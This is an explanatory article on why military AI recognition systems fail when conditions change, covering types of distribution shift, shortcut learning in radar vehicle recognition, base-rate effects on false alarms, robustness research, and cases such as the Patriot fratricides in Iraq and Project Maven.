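# Safety and security of military AI systems when conditions change

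## What do safety, security and changed conditions mean for a military AI system?

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use for work such as finding targets, steering drones, sorting intelligence reports and drafting plans. Most current ones are based on machine learning. Engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, rather than writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers closely enough. The resulting model tends to work well on material that resembles the examples and less well on other material. In war, the resemblance rarely lasts, because units move to new terrain, seasons change, and the enemy changes equipment and habits, sometimes just to make the model fail.

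A drone whose software picks out military vehicles in camera or radar images can illustrate most of the terms used here. Suppose engineers trained the software on images taken at exercise grounds in summer, testers found it accurate there, and a brigade now flies the drone over a town in winter.

### Automated, autonomous and advisory systems

An automated system carries out steps that its designers fixed beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds a set height. An autonomous system is given a goal and works out at least some of the steps itself, using data from its sensors. The difference is one of degree. There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bases the distinction on who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if,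 once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Under this definition, the same drone can fall into different classes. If its software only draws boxes on an operator's screen and the drone carries no warhead, the directive does not apply. If the operator picks out a column of tanks and an armed version homes in on that column, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the brigade launches it to look for tanks and strike whatever it finds, it is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the phrase "specific target group" has unclear limits, although the directive's glossary excludes general classes and particular models of tank. Just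 Security also gives a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, because the commander approved a strike on a formation that no longer exists.

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although homing in on a radar signal does not require image recognition. A very advanced recognition model, on the other hand, might only give advice. A system's autonomy depends as much on policy as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with only supervision,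 but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement.

That human check often depends on a radio link. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, most unmanned systems still need a continuous link to an operator, and jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. Partly for this reason, automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. But a drone relies most on its recognition model when the link is cut and no operator can look at the picture and correct a mistake. CSIS also argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition beyond the drone to the command software that assigns targets to drones. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

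The drone's software is a recognition model, which takes in an image and produces a label such as "tank" or "civilian lorry", usually with a score. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. Staff officers can use one to summarise reports or propose courses of action. Developers can also connect it to tools, a memory and a lasting goal, which turns it into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small error early in an agent's steps can grow into a consequential action later, whereas a wrong label from a recognition model is a single error that testers can count. Just Security notes that agents that advise commanders do not fit clearly into any of the Pentagon's categories. These agents do not fire weapons, but they can affect which targets a commander considers.

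### Safety and security

Safety engineering, which long predates machine learning, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm and a mishap as the harmful event. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, describes the discipline as minimising hazards, each with an expected severity and a predicted probability. For the drone, one hazard is that the software labels a farmer's lorry as a military truck, and the mishap is a strike on the lorry. The hazard's severity is the death of the people inside, and its probability depends on how often the software makes this error and how often somebody catches it in time.

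Under the American military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, as summarised in *System Safety* by the defence procurement guide AcqNotes, engineers should eliminate a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. Taking the warhead off the drone would eliminate the hazard of a mistaken strike, while requiring agreement between camera and radar, and then an operator's confirmation, would only reduce the risk. Engineers call the risk that remains after such measures the residual risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites the international standard's definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Safety in this sense allows for some risk, so somebody has to set a risk threshold, a level above which nobody may use the system without further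 measures.

Weapons complicate the definition of safety because they are meant to cause harm. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) deals with this by referring to accidental death, injury and damage. The directive on autonomy similarly uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense adds that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. A drone that never fired would be useless, and a force that relied on it might lose soldiers as a result.

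AI laboratories often use "safety" differently, to mean whether a model's aims match those of its makers, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether its abilities could help somebody do great damage. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace this usage to early worries about future systems with very high general ability, and they accept that a broad sense of the word can be useful in public debate. Khlaaf and Myers West are much more critical, arguing that the laboratories have taken a term that signals compliance with military standards and applied it to assessments that could not meet those standards, because a safety claim has to concern a particular use in a particular setting.

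A system can be safe in the AI laboratories' sense but not in the engineers' sense. A language model might refuse every request for malware and pursue no aims of its own, yet still confuse two villages with similar names in a targeting summary. The laboratory could fairly call it safe, but an engineer could not if a strike might follow from the summary. The drone's recognition model receives no requests, so its safety can't be judged by what it refuses. From here on, safety has the engineers' meaning: keeping the risk of unintended harm to people, property and one's own forces at a tolerable level.

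Security is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, deceive, disable or copy a system. Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. "Threat" usually refers to the adversary's intent and ability to do harm, and "attack" to the act of exploiting the vulnerability. The drone's assets include the model itself, which an enemy could copy from a captured aircraft, and its ability to label vehicles correctly. One vulnerability might be the model's reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data, such as the ground behind the vehicle. An enemy who discovers the shortcut can park on different ground to mislead the model.

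Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the message, the receiver's own calculation will not match the checksum, which reveals the error. A checksum does not protect against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage to the message may be identical, but the defences differ because only a forger adapts to them.

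### Four ways in which conditions change

Training conditions are the places, sensors, weather, objects and behaviour that the training data represent. A shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use; the technical literature calls it distribution shift. Let x stand for an input, here an image, and y for the true answer, here what the vehicle in it really is. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image together with that answer. A shift has occurred when

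P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

This inequality holds to some extent in almost every real deployment, so it is more useful to ask what has changed and by how much. The problem also arises with data other than images. Qi and colleagues warn that agents trained only on logged records may behave unpredictably if their surroundings differ even slightly from what the records cover.

In the simplest case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning does not. The drone's training pictures show tanks on green fields, but over the winter town it photographs tanks covered in snow. P(x), the distribution of images, has changed, while P(y | x), the probability of each answer for a given image, has not. A new camera, a steeper viewing angle or a radar set with a different resolution can also cause covariate shift. In principle, training on more pictures of the new kind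 fixes the problem, if they are available.

The proportions of military and civilian vehicles can also change while each kind of vehicle looks the same as before. This is usually called label shift, in which P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Suppose the software flags 95 of every 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 civilian ones. On a test set of 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it raises 950 correct flags and 20 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its flags are right. Over the town, the drone passes 2,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The software now raises 19 correct flags and about 40 false ones, so about two in three flags are on civilian vehicles, although its error rates for each kind of vehicle are the same as in the test. An operator who learned to trust the flags on the exercise ground would be wrong to trust them here.

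A harder problem arises when the same signs take on a different meaning. For example, pickup trucks with covered beds might carry a militia's ammunition in one district, and a month later, after the militia has left, families might be fleeing in the same trucks. P(y | x) has then changed, which is called concept shift, while P(x) may have stayed the same. Sharper cameras do not help because the two cases look the same in the image, so the correction has to come from people who know who is driving the trucks.

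Finally, an enemy can choose how conditions change. Crews can paint vehicles, hang nets, build decoys or plant false pictures where the developers collect their data. Any of the quantities above may change as a result. Unlike in the other forms of change, P_use now depends on the model, because the enemy looks for inputs on which it fails and supplies more of them. Snow, by contrast, falls regardless of which images the software handles badly. An average error rate from testing is therefore a poor guide to performance against an opponent who avoids the average case.

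Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, placing accidental shift under safety and deliberate manipulation under security. Intent is a workable test for assigning research and budgets, but it is often hard to apply on a battlefield. A crew that throws a net over its tank may want to hide from human eyes and know nothing of the software, but the net still defeats the model.

### The operating envelope

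An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and heights, in combination, at which it can safely fly. Similarly, an AI system's operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which someone has shown it to work. For the drone, this might specify daylight, a height between 200 and 800 metres, no snow cover, a list of vehicle types and a working satellite signal.

This kind of envelope has a weakness that the aircraft version mostly lacks. People define it using a few measurable quantities, but the model's output depends on many thousands of pixel values. The drone may fly at the right height on a clear day and still photograph a kind of roof, road or shadow that appeared in no training picture. It is then outside its training conditions even though it is within its written envelope, and no instrument reading shows this.

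Robustness is the degree to which performance holds under a particular change in conditions. If the drone's software labels 96 per cent of vehicles correctly in clear air, 94 per cent in haze and 60 per cent over snow, it is robust to haze but not to snow. Calling it "robust" without naming the change would not tell a commander when to rely on it. A model is brittle if it performs well inside the envelope but its performance falls steeply outside it. In one respect, a brittle model is more dangerous than one that performs poorly everywhere, because it passes its tests, while testers will reject the poor one.

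The American directive includes the idea of an "operating envelope" without using the term. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. This list covers both new terrain and new enemy tactics. The directive's definition of failure likewise covers coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks.

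The safety and security of military AI are worth treating together because the environment can expose by chance the same weakness in a model that an enemy exploits on purpose. Smoke from a burning field and smoke from an enemy generator can put the same grey haze in front of a drone's camera, take the drone outside the same operating envelope and produce the same wrong label. However, the enemy will use the generator again if it worked, while the fire will burn out whether or not it fooled the drone.

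## Why does a small change in surroundings cause large errors?

A model picks up shortcuts because training strengthens its reliance on anything in the pictures that reduces errors in predicting a label such as "tank". Tracks and a turret help, but so does gravel under the vehicle if the tanks in the pictures happened to stand on gravel and the lorries on grass. Testers will not spot the problem if they take their test pictures on the same exercise ground, where the tanks still stand on gravel.

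Suppose tanks and lorries are equally common and a model combines two independent cues, the vehicle's shape and the ground under it. The shape makes "tank" four times as likely as "lorry", and gravel makes it ten times as likely. Together they give odds of 40 to 1, so the model puts the probability of a tank at about 98 per cent. When the same tank drives onto grass, its shape still makes "tank" four times as likely, but the ground now makes "lorry" ten times as likely. The odds of a tank fall to 4 to 10, and the model labels it a lorry. A model that used only the shape would have answered "tank" in both places, with a probability of 80 per cent. But it would have made more errors on the exercise ground than the model that also used the ground cue, so developers who went by the test score would have rejected it.

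### Radar images with the vehicle removed

The clearest recent measurements of a shortcut in vehicle recognition come from synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a picture of the ground, even at night or through cloud. People find these pictures hard to read. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, put this down to speckle, distorted geometry and the complicated ways objects scatter radar waves. An operator who checks the software's label against the picture may therefore miss a mistake that would be obvious in a photograph.

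Since the 1990s, this software has mainly been tested on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. Current networks label about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. But most of the public images come from one location, and as early as 2004 researchers showed that several recognition methods owed their high scores to clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a modern network can label the images from clutter alone, and whether newer data or newer models remove the problem.

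Shaya trained the same network, ConvNeXt-Small, on different versions of the same images. The first version was the full image, 128 pixels on each side. The second blanked out a square around the vehicle, leaving only background, and the third blanked out everything outside that square. The square was the same size in every image of a set, because fitting it to each vehicle would have revealed the vehicle's size. A control version showed only the square's position, with no radar image, to test whether the vehicle's place in the frame was a clue. Shaya masked the training and test images in the same way. Each result is an average over three training runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, so it doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

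On MSTAR, the network labelled 99.1 per cent of the full images correctly. When Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a border 16 pixels wide, the network still got 73.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the vehicle alone, in a smaller square, it got 98.5 per cent right. A network can therefore score almost perfectly from the vehicle alone and fairly well without it, but the score on full images does not show how much each part contributed.

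The shortcut also appears in a dataset with more varied scenes, so MSTAR's uniform surroundings do not fully explain it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents this much larger set, built to replace MSTAR. It shows 40 types of civilian car, bus, lorry and special vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya's network scored 90.8 per cent on the full images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent, and the position of the square alone gave 5.2 per cent. The standard test probably contributes by assigning images to training and test sets at random. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the patch of ground around a particular van can turn up in both sets.

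### A change of scene

The background helped the network in those tests because it stayed the same. ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change test, in which a network trains on the two open landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and then recognises vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's network labelled 96.8 per cent of images correctly in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Hiding the background raised its accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent because, as in the example of the tank on grass, the background had led it to wrong answers. A network that saw only the background labelled 75.6 per cent of images correctly in the old scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones.

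The shortcut accounts for only part of this collapse. Even the network that was given only the square fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. The eight points that Shaya recovered may understate the effect of the background, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so much of the square still showed ground. But the radar image of the vehicle itself also changes with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees can put a vehicle in radar shadow, and that echoes from taller objects nearby can overlap the vehicle's own, an effect called layover. A network trained on vehicles in the open has had no examples of partly hidden ones, and training it to rely more on the vehicle would not by itself supply them.

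SARATR-X is a foundation model, meaning that its developers first trained it on a large general collection and then adapted it to particular tasks. That collection held about 180,000 radar images, whereas ConvNeXt-Small had started from ordinary photographs. Despite its broader training on radar, SARATR-X relied more on the background. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt-Small. The standard score did not reveal this difference, because the two models were nearly level on full images. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent, rising to 26.1 per cent when Shaya hid the background.

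Shaya offers a possible reason but has not tested it. SARATR-X learned by filling in missing parts of radar images, which may have taught it a great deal about the texture of terrain. The evidence covers only one foundation model with one training recipe. It is also unclear which of the two models does better in new scenes, because Liu and colleagues, using a different recipe, found SARATR-X slightly ahead, at 19.5 against 16.5 per cent. Neither score is high enough to be useful to a commander. Other researchers are trying to train networks to separate vehicles from clutter. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes one such method, which needs no hand-drawn outlines of the vehicles and improved on earlier results on both image sets.

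### Viewing angles and incomplete libraries

The higher or closer an aircraft flies, the steeper its view of a vehicle, which changes the vehicle's shadow and strongest echoes. To measure the effect, Shaya trained networks on every combination of four downward angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) except all four together, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every network received 230 images per vehicle type regardless of the number of angles, so that networks trained on more angles did not also get more data.

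Accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle, but average accuracy was 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks with one, two and three training angles scored 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 per cent. Adding an angle sometimes lowered accuracy. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent, while one whose images were split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9, because half of its images came from a less useful angle. Shaya notes that extra angles might help if each added many new images, but the study did not test this.

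Armed forces are likely to have many images of common vehicles and few of an enemy's newest one. Shaya imitated this by training the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten types at 15 degrees only. When the network had no training images of any type at 60 degrees, its accuracy at that angle was 22.4 per cent. Adding 60-degree images of the 30 types made it worse at recognising the other ten at that angle, and accuracy on them fell to 9.0 per cent.

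The network had learned another shortcut, this time based on the steep view rather than the gravel. Every training image at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 well-covered types, so the network treated a steep view as a sign of those types. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of types missing from the training images at that angle as well-covered ones, compared with the 75 per cent that random guessing would produce. It labelled the well-covered types correctly 68.6 per cent of the time at the same angle, so testers who checked only those would have thought it fairly competent there. At a gap of 15 degrees the effect was small, with a fall from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent. Shaya suggests a precaution that does not require a better network. The aircraft's viewing angle is known, so the software can calculate how far it is from the angle of each candidate type's nearest library image, and pass the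 picture to an analyst if the gap is large.

### When targets become rare

Large errors can also appear when a model performs exactly as well as it did in its tests. The drone from the earlier example had this problem over the winter town, where most of its flags were wrong because few of the vehicles were military. Let p be the proportion of vehicles that are military, s the sensitivity (the share of military vehicles that set off an alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of civilian vehicles that do). Then

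share of alarms that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in a test are military, 95 per cent of its alarms are right. If only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, it raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 28 per cent of its alarms are right.

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would help far more than detecting more military vehicles. If the detector caught all 20 military vehicles, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 28 to 29 per cent. To restore that share to 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in a thousand. A test with 500 civilian vehicles is too small to establish a rate that low, because it would probably produce one false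 alarm or none.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied a real case in which they could check every alarm against an independent record. Their detector searched share-futures prices for jumps caused by official economic announcements, and a calendar showed which announcements had taken place. When all the candidates were real, 100 per cent of the alarms were right. The figure was 91 per cent where 82 per cent of candidates were real, and 18 per cent where about one in ten was. Someone who averaged the first two results would have expected about 95 per cent in the third setting. Huang and colleagues point out that if nearly every item in a test is real, the false-alarm rate can hardly be measured, because very few items could cause a false alarm. The same problem arises in a military exercise in which most of the vehicles are targets.

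Image recognition behaves the same way. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which eleven teams built software to find early cancer in pictures of the gullet, with about one cancerous picture for every hundred healthy ones. Several systems were good at ranking suspicious pictures above healthy ones, but for most of them the share of correct alarms was low. In the development phase, one team's system ranked a cancerous picture above a healthy one about 78 per cent of the time, but when the threshold was low enough to catch 90 per cent of cancers, only about one alarm in a hundred was right. Jaspers and colleagues add that people also overlook things that rarely occur, and that frequent false alarms can wear down the clinicians who check them. If the same holds for drone operators, human confirmation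 is weakest where most alarms are false.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that it is possible to correct for changed proportions without knowing the true answers. If p is the share of vehicles that are military, the detector above should flag a share equal to 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p). If it flags 6.8 per cent of vehicles, p is 2 per cent, and its operators can conclude that most alarms are false. But this works only if the error rates are the same as in the test. Suppose unfamiliar ground has raised the false-alarm rate from 5 to 6.8 per cent and there are no military vehicles in the area. The detector again flags 6.8 per cent of vehicles and its operators again calculate that 2 per cent are military, but every alarm is false.

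### Slopes and cliffs

Writers on military AI often call AI models brittle, which implies that performance falls steeply just outside familiar conditions. Lohn (2020) tested this in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* by degrading 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, and hiding part of the picture with one large patch or many small ones. Each was applied at ten strengths. Five networks of the time then labelled the degraded pictures without retraining.

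Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the pictures got worse, though it sometimes fell more suddenly. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same area. Two of the networks coped well with changes in brightness, and two others coped well with noise. Lohn concluded that the networks were less brittle than their reputation suggests, and was more worried that error rates even in familiar conditions were far above what safety standards allow.

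Two later studies made this finding less reassuring. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that models that resisted artificial alterations, such as added noise, were little or no better at handling natural changes, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object in other settings. Only training on more varied data helped against several natural changes, and even that left most of the loss in accuracy. The gradual declines Lohn found were all responses to artificial alterations.

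The other study, *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023), found that accuracy can fall slowly at first and then sharply as conditions move further from those in training. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits that were either clean or very slightly noisy, then tested them at ten rising levels of noise. A large network with ordinary training read 97.4 per cent of the digits correctly at the fourth level, 84.0 per cent at the fifth and 54.8 per cent at the sixth. A tester who had stopped at the fourth level would have called it robust. Maps of which pixels mattered most suggested that the ordinary networks relied on small local details of the pen strokes, which predict the digit very well until noise obscures them. Training on badly degraded images did not always help. It protected networks against all milder levels of noise, but networks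 trained on strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than networks that had never seen a rotated digit.

These experiments used older models, and current ones cope better with natural changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's general vision model gained 13 percentage points over the previous version on ObjectNet, a test that shows objects in a variety of scenes. Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Random noise now has little effect on the best of them. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), ten models answered questions about spatial and physical relations as the noise in the pictures increased. Between the clean and the noisiest pictures, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1, the largest drop of the ten.

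Other alterations still cause abrupt failures, and they aren't always the ones that look worst to a person. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 133 alterations to the pictures in a general question-answering test and ran the test on nine open models. Depending on the model, 64 to 90 per cent of the mild alterations lowered scores by no more than one point. But a mild "glass blur", which mimics looking through uneven glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, whereas severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. The worst alterations, which included resizing the picture and bending it slightly out of shape, lowered scores by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 alterations at their greatest strength. A camera that looks straight down has no natural "up", and some video links resize pictures automatically, so a military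 user could run into either problem without noticing any change.

How quickly performance falls depends on what a model uses to reach its answer. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise typefaces, which differ in fine detail. Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate of three models on clean images, at 66.7 per cent, but it lost 17.3 points when the images were blurred, while the weaker Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46 and 53 per cent under every alteration. According to the study, the stronger model used fine edges that blur destroys, while the weaker one used coarser shapes that survive. Moderate blur also did limited harm to the four open models in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), whose accuracy broke down only when blur was heavy or only a small part of the picture was left. But blur and misleading documents together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate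 effects, which tests that vary one condition at a time would miss.

None of those models was built to find vehicles. For radar, Liu and colleagues tested the same ten recognition methods each time, changing one condition at a time between training and test.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt (% correct) | Best of ten methods (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Different radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
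| Different polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Downward angle of 30° instead of 15° | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Downward angle of 45° instead of 15° | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Downward angle of 60° instead of 15° | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle seen from other compass directions | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Cluttered scenes instead of open ones | 16.5 | 33.6 |

Some of the loss in every row after the first comes from smaller training sets. This can't explain the differences between rows, because the networks in the polarisation and downward-angle tests trained on equal numbers of images. A new frequency band or polarisation causes a modest loss. The loss grows steeply as the downward angle changes, and because the data come in steps of 15 degrees, it is unclear whether there is a sharper drop between steps. The change of scene causes a sudden, large loss for all ten methods.

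The odds in the tank-on-gravel example suggest why. Noise and moderate blur weaken the cues that a model uses, so the odds of 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 both shrink towards 1 to 1 and accuracy falls towards chance. This happens slowly if the cue is coarse and quickly if it is a fine detail. A new scene or a gap in the library can reverse a cue, so that it favours the wrong answer at full strength. Noise also varies by degree, so testers have a chance to see performance begin to fall. A move from open ground into a town gives less warning because the unit does not pass through intermediate landscapes.

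A sudden drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model warned the operator about it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on one set of questions fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent under the heaviest blur, but the models did not consistently decline to answer or report that they could not make out the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models predicted how much accuracy they would lose under various conditions. Most overestimated the loss from blur but underestimated the loss from crowded pictures, which is the more dangerous error. With 21 to 50 objects in view, 22 of 27 models predicted about the same accuracy as with one to three, and every open model lost more accuracy than it had predicted. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses on degraded pictures much better than the open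 models did, but the average loss of other models was still a slightly better guide than their own forecasts.

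## What happened when military systems met conditions they were not prepared for?

Armed forces had trouble with changed conditions long before they used machine learning. The best-documented case involves Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by fixed rules and can fire on those it classifies as hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

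### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's procedures, displays and software were a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. The system ran largely by itself and crews learned to trust it, which suited heavy missile attacks that leave no time to weigh each decision. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

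Because there were so few real targets, a tiny error rate became a serious one, as it did for the drone over the winter town. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which a test with a few hundred flights would almost certainly miss. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted only eleven engagements by American batteries, so two of the eleven, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so.

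The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first loss. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters and so threatens the battery itself. The rules for this class were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

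Several checks could still have saved the aircraft. The battery sent an encrypted radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft nearby. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

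After this loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing. That precaution contributed to the second loss, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

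Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. Patriot's engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. A series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, as Hawley reported in 2007, but the crews' training did not include this finding. The radio identification system had also performed badly in many exercises. So the conditions in Iraq exposed weaknesses that parts of the Army already knew about.

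The evidence on Patriot is unusually good, partly because an allied government lost an aircraft and published a summary of its inquiry. But the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report remains secret.

### The date line and a dead battery

In February 2007, the computers of several F-22 fighters failed at the international date line as the aircraft flew from Hawaii to Japan. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said on CNN that the pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications, and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii in good visibility. The Air Force then corrected the software. This account rests on a television interview rather than a published inquiry, so its details are less certain than those of the Tornado's loss. But the date line's position was already known, and engineers could have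 simulated the crossing on the ground.

An even smaller change caused deaths in Afghanistan in 2001. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described the case in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. American soldiers were using an electronic device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the soldiers. Like the Patriot crews, they had a display that looked normal. The F-22 pilots knew at once that something was wrong because their systems failed so completely. Recognition models usually fail in the less obvious way, by giving a wrong label that looks the same as a right one.

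### Project Maven in four countries

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with image recognition. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name now covers a whole programme. The Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many data feeds, is one part of it. The failures described here occurred in the recognition models. Most of the public evidence on these failures comes from Manson, who published a book about the project in 2026 and gave several interviews about it.

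Developers had adapted some early models from ones that recognised wedding cakes and bridal veils. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalls that the models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. The first models went to Somalia, where they processed each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

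The published figures on these early models may measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a press report that the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find it useful. Both figures could be true, because a model that recognises 80 per cent of people and vehicles will still raise mostly false alarms if it mistakes enough trees and rocks for them. Nobody can tell whether the figures conflict without knowing what "accuracy" meant in the press report.

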